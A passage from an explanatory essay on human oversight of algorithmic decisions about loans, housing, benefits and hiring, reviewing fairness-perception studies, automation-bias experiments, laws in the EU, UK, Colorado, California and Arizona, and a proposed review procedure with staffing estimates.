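MacCoun discusses competing explanations of why people want a voice. One is that they expect it to improve their result. Another is that being listened to shows them that they count as members of the group. The first explanation fits the sceptical view that a hearing matters only because it brings out facts.

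In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley ran an experiment in which an experimenter set work targets for students. Some students gave their views before he set the target, some gave them after he had told them it was final, and the rest gave none. Those who spoke afterward rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand. So people value both influence and being heard. The risk is that an agency could improve its fairness ratings by listening to people whose cases it has already closed.

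### Reduced to numbers

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reported that people judged algorithmic decisions about employees less fair than identical decisions by humans. The researchers traced the difference to a sense that algorithms reduce people by turning their qualities into numbers (quantification) and ignoring the circumstances around those numbers (decontextualization). Employees also reported less commitment to an organisation when an algorithm evaluated them.

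The decisions were identical, so better results can't explain why people preferred humans. But the finding is about what people believe, and they may give the human too much credit. A manager with a spreadsheet can ignore an employee's circumstances as thoroughly as an algorithm can. A Cigna patient who knew only that a doctor had signed her denial might well have felt better about it, even if the doctor had spent barely a second on her case.

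People don't seem to mind software that helps a human decide. In four online studies by Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, participants in the role of job applicants rated recruitment by algorithm as less fair than recruitment by people, whether or not those people had an algorithm's help. That suggests involving a human would satisfy applicants, but how much depends on what the human does.

### A refused loan

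Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge a bank that had refused a loan to a fictional applicant called Kim. The researchers varied four parts of the story:

- Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.
- The bank either gave no reasons, or explained how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the answer.
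- The software worked alone, or a bank employee checked its decision whenever its confidence was low.
- Kim could not contest the refusal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a new person to decide afresh from the original information.

Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a chance to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. The employee's oversight had no detectable effect on how fair they rated the procedure (p = 0.95). In a further analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

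In free comments, 75 participants still asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version of the story included the employee, and 47 brought up having a chance to discuss the case with a person. The employee in the story didn't offer that chance. He looked only at cases the software was unsure about, so readers couldn't tell whether he had seen Kim's.

The benefit of contesting was also more limited than the headline result suggests. It was largest on the question of whether Kim could get the decision corrected, which comes close to asking whether an appeal existed. Ratings of Kim's voice and influence stayed negative on a scale from −3 to 3:

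| Kim's options after the refusal | Voice | Influence over the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send new information to the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a new person for a fresh decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The two ways of contesting did about equally well overall, which doesn't fit well with the view that the human is what matters. However, in an analysis the researchers had not planned, participants rated the option with a new person as more ethical. But in another unplanned analysis, adding the employee slightly lowered ratings of the bank's consistency and freedom from bias. In addition, 39 participants volunteered that software helps to remove human prejudice.

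Other studies conflict with parts of this. Yurrita and colleagues cite work by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that none of the several appeal designs they tried made people think the process fairer. They also cite Araujo and colleagues, who argued that people may consider algorithms fairer than human experts for high-impact decisions in justice and health. People often want a human decision-maker, but this varies with the task and with what they expect the human to be like.

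### A warning letter from the city

A later experiment gave the human a larger role. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) based its experiment on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed to find homes that owners were illegally letting to tourists. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who let their own homes to visitors, then showed an online sample of 223 people different versions of the system. In half of the versions, the software decided and the owner got a warning letter. In the others, the software only flagged a home, and a civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send the letter.

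Participants rated the civil servant working with the software as more able and more benevolent (showing more goodwill towards the owner) than the software alone. But the average benevolence rating rose only from −1.68 to −0.49 on the same scale from −3 to 3, so participants on average still thought the arrangement lacked goodwill.

Benevolence also mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers considered all the ratings together, people who thought the decision-maker able and principled also thought the process fair, but benevolence ratings had no detectable additional association with fairness. Perhaps people can accept a decision from an official who doesn't seem to care about them if she seems competent and honest. The experiment didn't vary these qualities separately, so it can't confirm this.

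The civil servant never met the owner, so even a reviewer whom the person never meets can give them some assurance that a capable human made the decision. The civil servant decided each case herself, whereas the bank employee only caught some of the software's possible errors. Yurrita and colleagues think her larger role may explain why they found an effect when the loan experiment did not, though they also measured people's views differently.

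She seems less able to supply the rest. She can't give the owner a voice unless something he wrote is in the file. He learns her reasons only if she writes them down, and he can hold her to them only if he can find out who she is. Her neutrality may be no better than the software's. Her work can still correct a mistake for an applicant who doesn't know she exists, but it can't make him feel that anyone considered him.

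Both experiments asked people to judge a stranger's case from about a page of text, and no participant lost a loan or paid a fine. Neither experiment included a version in which a person decided without software. Some of the coldness that participants saw may therefore have come from the city rather than its AI. The researchers suspect that a warning letter seemed harsh whoever sent it, and that people resent authorities they can't avoid.

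### Comfort and power

The 21 interviews in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) show more fully what is missing when people don't see the civil servant. The interviewees reacted to a mock letter that accused them of illegal letting, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone.

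They all wanted first to know why the system had picked them out. The researchers gave them a list of factors with numbers, such as the street and the floor area, but nothing on it showed what they had done wrong. They generally preferred a human reviewer to an algorithmic one, and hoped for someone who would listen actively and help find a solution. One wanted "to be heard before being given a warning". Many objected to having to prove their innocence after a machine's mistake, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

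These interviewees owned homes they could let to tourists, and several worked in computing, engineering or law. They may have more confidence in a phone call than a tenant facing eviction does.

The interviewees also wanted two different things. One wanted the comfort of speaking to somebody who could understand what she was afraid of. Others wanted somebody with the power to change the decision, which they thought an AI would lack. A sympathetic helpline clerk may have no authority over the case, while a brusque one may read the new evidence and reverse the refusal.

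The difference matters if an agency has a language model answer distressed claimants. Bloom and his co-authors could be right that simulated empathy makes people feel better, and a kind reply at midnight may be worth having, but it doesn't reopen a case. It could even do harm if a woman who was denied a grant because of arrears her former partner caused felt so well treated that she didn't appeal. An agency that asks only whether claimants liked the reply would count her case as a success.

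Some people want an ally as well as a decision-maker. A few of the interviewees described contesting a decision as a fight, and many wanted an independent third party to ask questions on their behalf. *Contestability on the Margins* describes intermediaries who already do this for applicants to public services. It suggests that systems should ask applicants whether they want to be connected with an intermediary, because providing only contact details leaves applicants to take the first step. An intermediary can listen, explain and argue for an applicant wholeheartedly because she doesn't have to weigh other applicants' claims. But she can't answer for a decision she didn't make.

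### Is there a right to a human decision?

The evidence so far concerns what people like, but a process can wrong someone who is content with it. The moral case for a human decision-maker usually rests on dignity. Yurrita and colleagues note that legal scholars defend human intervention on this ground, and they contrast a person with her "data shadow", the part of her that someone has measured.

1. A person can give reasons for what she did, and she may act differently from other people with the same record.
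2. A decision made from the record alone gives her no chance to do this. It treats her as whatever such people usually turn out to be.
3. Respect for her therefore requires that someone able to understand her account hears it and answers it.
4. Only a human can do that, so she is owed a human decision-maker even when the software would be right.

The argument explains what might be wrong with how the man with ample savings was treated. But its first three steps also count against many human decisions. A clerk who refuses him based on the form alone, without calling him, treats him just as the second step describes. The Dutch parents did get a human hearing, but for years it didn't help them.

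Aziz Huq, a legal scholar whom Green cites, doubts that a general right to a human decision is advisable. The studies of bail judges and football upsets support his doubt, because they suggest that sending everyone to a human would give some people worse decisions.

Talking with each of the 400 rent applicants for twenty minutes would also take 133 hours, or about 19 working days for one official. The 100 people who get grants would probably rather skip the conversation and get the money sooner.

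A defender of the right to a human decision-maker can reply that people keep their rights even when exercising them leads to worse results on average. She could also let people waive the right, so that someone who fears an official's prejudice could choose the software and someone who wants to be heard could choose the official. That is a reasonable answer if the choice is real, but an agency could remove the choice in practice by making the queue for a human so long that nobody in urgent need can wait.

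Much of the dispute is about whether a human has to make the decision or only has to answer for it. The third step of the dignity argument supports the second, weaker requirement. The man with savings would gain more from twenty minutes with an official who can explain the refusal, and reverse it if he shows that it is wrong, than from one who signed it without speaking to him. The loan experiment fits this view, since participants gave better ratings when Kim could contest the refusal, while the employee's checks did not improve ratings. It doesn't settle the matter, because ratings also improved when Kim could contest the refusal only through the same software.

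That result casts doubt on the fourth step. If a language model could take in a claimant's story, explain the refusal and change it when she was right, a sceptic would say that nothing was missing. Weizenbaum's warning suggests that something might be, because no human would be responsible for the answer and she would have nobody to hold to account. An agency could meet that objection by naming an official who answers for the model's decisions and can undo them, even if the official doesn't make each one.

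Human review after a decision can come too late. A defendant who spends a week in jail before anyone hears him may have lost his job by then, and a family with nowhere to sleep that night can't wait for an appeal. People in cases like these have the strongest claim to a human hearing before the decision.

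## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

American constitutional law recognised a right to be heard long before agencies used scoring software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a welfare office must give a recipient a hearing before it stops her payments, because she may have nothing to live on while she waits for an appeal. She can speak in person, and an impartial official has to decide and give reasons. The Court limited this rule in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards.

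Newer laws on automated decisions start instead with how much a human took part. Some exempt a decision if a person really made it. Under others, a person who has been refused has a right to human review.

Suppose the woman whose former partner took her wages applies to a private letting company. Software gives her a low score because of her arrears, and an employee signs the refusal.

### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

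Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by statute, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

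Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it doesn't apply to the refusal if the employee's signature makes it a human decision. European regulators tried to prevent this kind of evasion in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under these, a token gesture isn't enough, and the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

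In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions harder to evade. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would have to explain the decision without knowing how the score worked, while the agency that did know would owe no explanation.

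If the letting company buys its scores from a screening firm and its employees nearly always follow them, the screening firm may have made an automated decision, even if an employee signs the final decision. The court didn't specify how often an employee must follow a score before she counts as drawing strongly on it, so it's unclear whether 70% of the time would be enough.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's human reviewers. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems found signs of fraud, and it said members of a risk team had looked at the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the deactivations.

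Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions about drivers. The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

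The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025. The new text would list the circumstances in which an organisation may fully automate a decision, and would make clear that a contract can justify automation even if a human could have made the same decision. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

### What the AI Act demands of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to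 support them.

These duties mostly concern what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for each case or require her to contact anyone. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions, but not to a hearing.

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

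### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

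The Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health data. A housing provider whose software used data about a tenant's illness would therefore face more restrictions than one whose software did not.

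Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, a reviewer can't apply the system's recommendations routinely. She has to weigh and interpret them, consider all the input data as well as additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the system.

But an organisation that meets this standard no longer has to provide the safeguards. The Act gives the woman with arrears the right to make representations and to obtain a second decision, made by a human, if software alone refuses her, but not if the letting company's employee is meaningfully involved in the refusal. The GDPR has the same structure. This arrangement makes sense if the employee has already heard her case, but neither law requires that.

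### Colorado's burden of proof

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, companies are not exempt simply because a human reviews each output, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's guide, *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The governor signed the bill in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, loans and insurance if a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

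The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter that quotes the adopted text, the rules presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed the score before or while deciding. In one of the rules' examples, a manager interviews every candidate and looks at work samples, but also sees the scores. The presumption applies to her, and she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review, but not if she just hires the top name on the list.

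An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently analysed substantial information other than the output. It can also show that she had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do this. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. This gives employers a reason to value disagreement, whereas the child protection workers in Allegheny County worried about how managers would see a record of their disagreement.

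When the Attorney General's office announced a hearing on the rules in August, it also asked for comments on a standard that would accept proof that the manager recorded her own judgment before seeing the output (National Law Review, *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing*, 2026). Such proof would address anchoring more directly than a record of how long she spent on the review.

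The presumption only settles whether the law covers a decision. If a covered decision goes against someone, the company has to tell her within 30 days what part the software played. She can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines as review by someone who can change the decision, has training, considers the relevant primary evidence available, and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. Staney reports that the company has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 to complete the review, and that AI "may not assist" in it.

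The woman with arrears might get a better review in Colorado than in Britain, but it could come six weeks after she needed somewhere to live. An October draft would have required companies to pause the adverse decision, where possible, while they corrected inaccurate data, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Her data are accurate, though, because she does owe the rent, and the file is missing the reason she fell behind.

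The right to review also has a large exception, because companies have to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists potential harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available among the factors. A company that declines to offer review must support its decision with specific evidence.

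Many of the decisions discussed so far fall outside the law. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Department of Law said in October that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. The law would therefore cover a private letting company but not a city's rent grant scheme.

Nobody is enforcing the law yet. The rules become final 20 days after publication, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that a court order bars the state's Attorney General from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion. The firm adds that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion and might not file it.

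### California and Arizona

California's privacy regulations follow the European pattern. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*. The rules don't apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the letting company's employee meets these conditions, California's rules don't apply, but Colorado's probably still would unless the company rebutted the presumption.

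A business covered by California's rules generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision. It can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the result, but it must let people send information for the reviewer to consider.

Arizona's narrower law, House Bill 2175, took effect in July 2026. It requires a health insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, such as software or a nurse. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening a file, as former Cigna employees described, would break this rule. But the law sets no minimum review time, so an insurer and a regulator could disagree about how quickly a doctor can review a claim individually.

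Arizona's law also makes denying a claim slower than paying it, because an insurer can pay a claim without involving the medical director. A form that requires reasons only when a caseworker rejects the software's recommendation has the opposite effect.

### The tests compared

In the table, "guidance" marks a requirement that comes from regulators' guidance rather than from the legislation itself.

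| Law | Authority to change the result | Competence | Time | Information | Duty to hear the person | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes (guidance) | Yes (guidance) | Not specified | All relevant data (guidance) | Only if the decision is solely automated and rests on contract or consent | Organisation must show that human involvement was real |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Competence and training | Not specified | The system's abilities and limits | None; a right to an explanation in many cases | Technical documents and system logs |
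| UK, 2025 Act | Yes (guidance) | Yes (guidance) | Not specified | All input data and additional factors (guidance) | Only if there was no meaningful human involvement | Organisation must be able to show that it complied |
| Colorado | Yes | Training; expertise also helps to rebut the presumption | "Reasonably necessary" time helps to rebut the presumption | Primary evidence, and how the system works | Review on request, if commercially reasonable | Evidence of independent review, or of why the company declined one |
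| California | Yes | Must know how to interpret the output | Not specified | The output and other relevant information | Only if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Risk assessment before use |
| Arizona | Yes | Medical director | Not specified | Enough for independent medical judgment | None | Not specified |

Nearly all these laws deal with the reviewer's authority and competence. Only Colorado's rules mention time, although a reviewer with seven minutes for each file can't use her authority to pursue a fact that isn't in it. Colorado lets an employer prove in its own defence that a reviewer had enough time, but doesn't require that every reviewer have it.

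### Can a reviewer comply and still ignore hardship?

None of these laws expressly requires a reviewer to consider hardship. They mostly require that a human be able to disagree with the system, and some let the person affected explain her circumstances to that human. If the woman with arrears writes to explain about her former partner, and the reviewer reads her letter and replies that the company counts arrears whatever their cause, the reviewer may have done everything the law requires.

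Even the broader phrases allow this. British guidance tells reviewers to consider additional factors, but doesn't specify which ones. Colorado's reviewers have to consider "relevant" evidence, and relevance depends on what the decision is supposed to be based on. If the company's policy is to consider only the amount owed, the reason for the arrears is arguably irrelevant. Harm to the consumer is among Colorado's factors, but it helps determine whether a company has to offer a review, not what the reviewer should decide.

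The Dutch judges who upheld the childcare repayments had full authority, legal training and the parents' evidence, so they would have passed most of these tests easily.

A duty to consider hardship usually has to come from the law that governs the decision itself. Some benefit rules let officials waive a debt that would cause serious hardship, and a reviewer applying those rules has to look for such hardship. English public law also has a more general principle. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords accepted that a public authority with discretion can adopt a policy, but held that it must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An authority that gave applicants no way to raise an unlisted fact would risk breaking this principle, whether it used software or clerks. The authority could still refuse an applicant after hearing her, and the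 principle doesn't bind a private letting company.

### Do these mandates protect people or the system?

Green thinks laws of this kind can do more harm than good. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 23 were proposed or enacted legislation, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial risk assessment tools. He found that the documents appealed to human rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that human oversight protects either. The evidence they did cite usually raised doubts about oversight, particularly because people tend to rely too much on algorithms.

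Green argues that people mostly can't do the overseeing that these policies expect of them. Because lawmakers assume they can, a human in the loop makes a flawed or inappropriate algorithm seem acceptable. The agency can then use it with less scrutiny, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift responsibility to a low-level employee. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. He isn't proposing that governments drop human oversight and let the software decide.

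Colorado's recent history gives his argument some support. The 2026 Act replaced a 2024 law that would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems, run risk-management programmes and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. As the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes, the new Act drops these duties and concentrates on transparency about adverse outcomes. The legislature kept human review of individual refusals, to the extent commercially reasonable, but removed duties to examine the system as a whole. Companies had objected to those duties anyway, so this doesn't show that human review caused their removal. But a right to ask for a human may have made the removal easier to defend.

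Defenders of human review can reply that a legal duty creates evidence and makes someone answer for the decision. The Uber drivers won in Amsterdam because Article 22 let a court examine the quality of the human review, and Uber couldn't show what its reviewers knew. Without the duty, Uber would have had no reason to describe its risk team. Colorado's presumption goes further, because an employer that wants to rely on its reviewers' judgment has to be ready to show how they used it. The EDPS similarly recommends, though not as an interpretation of the law, that organisations presume a decision is automated where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

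The reply is strongest against Green's claim that human oversight only provides a false sense of security. An organisation that must prove its reviewers had time and expertise can't rely on a signature alone, and it will find it harder to blame a reviewer if its own records show that she had two minutes for the file. The reply is weaker against his objection to the algorithm itself, because a company could keep perfect records of careful reviewers applying a score that should never have been part of the decision.

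Evidence is also useful only if somebody can act on it. The drivers in Amsterdam could take Uber to court themselves, but Colorado's Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Staney notes that only the Attorney General can enforce it, and that companies have 60 days to correct violations. If the letting company gave the woman with arrears a careless review, she could complain, but she would depend on the Attorney General to demand the records.

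## How should review be designed so that need can change the outcome?

An agency can meet every legal requirement for human review even if its reviewers never act on hardship. If it wants need to change outcomes, it has to know which omission it is trying to correct.

When the system's objective gives need no weight, someone with public authority has to decide how much need should count before the agency hires reviewers. Otherwise, each reviewer would have to invent her own weight, and an applicant's chances would depend on who opened the file. When the record lacks a decisive fact, somebody has to contact the applicant before the decision, and she also needs a way to request a review herself. If nobody has heard the applicant, she needs someone who will listen and has the power to act.

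### Justifying the system before relying on reviewers

Green proposes a process he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it must publish a written justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it.

The agency must first show that the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by its results in open and rigorous tests.

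| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with advice from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with advice from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

The agency must also show that its staff can oversee the software. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job, followed by monitoring once the system is running. He thinks everyone should assume the oversight doesn't work until the agency has such evidence. None of the policies he surveyed required tests like these before an agency adopted an algorithm.

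For the approval, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They have to publish a report on the technology, and the council discusses it at a public meeting. A council could set the weight on need in the same way. In the housing example, councillors could decide how much more a point of risk removed from household A should count than a point removed from household B.

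Elected bodies can choose harshly. The Dutch inquiry blamed parliament as well as officials for the childcare repayments, and people who are about to lose their homes rarely attend council meetings. Approval also delays any help the software would give. The child protection score in Colorado seems to have prevented injuries, but its researchers tested it in a randomised trial, which is better evidence than Green's laboratory experiments would provide. Still, voters and journalists can challenge a weight that councillors have voted on more easily than equal weights that a design team adopted without noticing.

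Public weights still can't cover a trouble that nobody foresaw, which is what the reviewers are for.

### A procedure for one application

Take the woman whose former partner took her wages. A city that wanted her reason for the arrears to count could handle rent grants like this:

1. Before deciding anything, the city asks every applicant whether something has happened that the form doesn't show, and offers a call.
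2. It picks cases for a full review: applicants who ask for one, those whom a wrong refusal would hurt most, those whom a teacher or advice worker has raised concerns about, and a random sample of the rest.
3. The reviewer reads the applicant's own words, calls her, and records a provisional decision with a reason.
4. The software's output then appears, and the reviewer makes a final decision.
5. If the provisional decision and the output disagree, a second reader looks at the case, whichever of them the reviewer finally preferred.
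6. The applicant receives the reasons and the reviewer's name, and can reply before a refusal takes effect.

Asking everyone takes little effort, but the city needs to give people a safe way to answer, because a family fleeing violence may share a phone with the person it is fleeing. The city also shouldn't assume that people who don't answer have nothing to tell.

### When the record looks ordinary

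Agencies often send reviewers the cases where the software's confidence score is low. This works when the recorded facts support different decisions, but fails when the decisive fact isn't in the record, because a missing fact can't lower the score.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same record of arrears, and the software estimates that each has a 12% chance of keeping their flat with a grant. For 50 of them, a former partner caused the arrears and has since left, so their real chance is 80%. The other 950 have a chance of about 8.4%, which makes the average 12%.

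If the city reviews applicants who score between 40% and 60%, it reviews none of the 50. If it widens the range to include 12%, all 1,000 qualify for review, and nothing in the files shows the reviewer which 50 to call. Any rule that selects cases by the recorded facts $x$ gives people with identical records the same chance of review, whatever has happened to them.

The software can still help select cases by finding applicants with children and no savings, for whom a wrong refusal would do the most harm, as long as those facts are on file. The random sample shows the city how often decisive facts are missing among people who never ask for a review, and which kinds of record tend to lack them. If applicants repeatedly say on calls that a former partner took the rent money, the city can add a question about it to the form.

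### Does it help to judge before seeing the output?

An agency could try to prevent anchoring by hiding the system's output until the reviewer has recorded her own judgment. Experiments suggest that this protects her first judgment but does much less to protect her final decision.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's assessments from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Both groups took around 190 seconds per image on average.

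But judging first did not significantly improve accuracy. The AI was more accurate overall than the radiologists, and those who had judged first hardly used it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 assessments, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. The order barely mattered for findings that needed immediate care. The two groups agreed with the AI's flags for these findings 67% and 65% of the time, possibly because the radiologists thought harder about them.

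Unlike the radiologists, members of the public did not stick to their first judgments. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge defendants from witness testimony, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong in the last of three cases. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them were right at this point, not significantly more than the 34.2% of people who saw the AI's assessment first and faced the same choice. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no significant difference. With the AI's assessment on the screen, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases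 where it was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment. Another 58 gave the right answer, and the other 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A benefits official might similarly halve a penalty that she had thought entirely wrong a minute earlier.

Some evidence also supports showing the output first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85% on average and those who used it after giving their own answers scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who used the AI first did 8.9% better, a significant difference.

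Doctors without the AI scored 75%, well below the AI's own score, so it isn't surprising that they gained from using it early. Unlike those doctors, a reviewer who has just spoken to an applicant knows something the software doesn't. In all these experiments, the person and the AI judged the same images or text, so none of them tested whether people keep relying on a fact that only they know. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives some reason for hope. In its exploratory analysis, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds that a participant would switch to the AI's answer. Reviewers who have heard the applicant's story may well be more confident, but the analysis covered only 27 people, none of whom was deciding about a person in need.

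Reviews of other research are mixed too. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding the AI's output or making people commit to an answer first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three similar interventions failed when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. If a step requires a written answer, officials under pressure may type anything to reach the next screen.

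An agency should probably still ask for the provisional decision. It seems to take little time, and it records what the reviewer thought before the software influenced her. But she shouldn't have to resolve a disagreement with the software on her own. Agudo and colleagues recommend that the person judge first, that the AI give a second opinion, and that someone else settle any conflict. The agency should send these cases to a second reviewer automatically, because Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who had judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

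If the software is a language model, the agency should also generate its output before the reviewer writes anything and keep the output separate from the reviewer's assessment, because a second opinion influenced by the first is a poor check on it. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so.

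### What to put on the screen

The reviewer should read the applicant's full letter first. A summary may leave out a sentence about a funeral, and the reviewer would not know it was missing. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman suggest that software highlight the important passages and leave the rest of the document in view.

Nielsen and colleagues also criticise chat windows that show a single answer. Their main example is Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. By the time the court published his opinion, Google had replaced one of the models he used. When they repeated his questions about a year later, Google's newer model didn't reliably lean toward the same answer.

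When a housing office uses a language model to rank households, the ranking can change between runs. A reviewer who sees only one ranking will give it too much weight. The office should run the model several times and show the reviewer how much the answers vary. It should also store the instructions, outputs, date and model version, because without them nobody can later establish what the reviewer saw.

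### How many reviewers does this take?

Suppose the office decides 200 cases a day, and a reviewer works 420 minutes a day. If one reviewer checks every case, she has $420 / 200 = 2.1$ minutes for each. A review with a phone call takes 30 minutes, so she can do 14 a day. To give all 200 applicants that kind of review, the office needs $200 / 14 \approx 14.3$ reviewers, so it must employ 15.

Few offices will pay for that. The procedure above costs much less, because most applicants get only the opening question. With invented but plausible numbers, a day's work might look like this:

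| Task | Cases | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading applicants' replies to the opening question | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Full reviews on request, on referral or because of high stakes | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Full reviews of a random sample | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Second readings | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| All tasks | | | 1,640 |

That is enough work for 3.9 reviewers. Four could do it if none were ever ill and every applicant answered the phone, but five is more realistic. The drawback is that 160 of the 200 applicants never speak to anyone, including some who would have had something relevant to say.

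An office that can afford only one reviewer should have her review 14 cases properly instead of glancing at all 200. It would then be open about the other 186 decisions being automatic. This may bring legal duties that a reviewer's signature would have avoided, but it is more honest about how the decisions are made.

### Powers and paperwork

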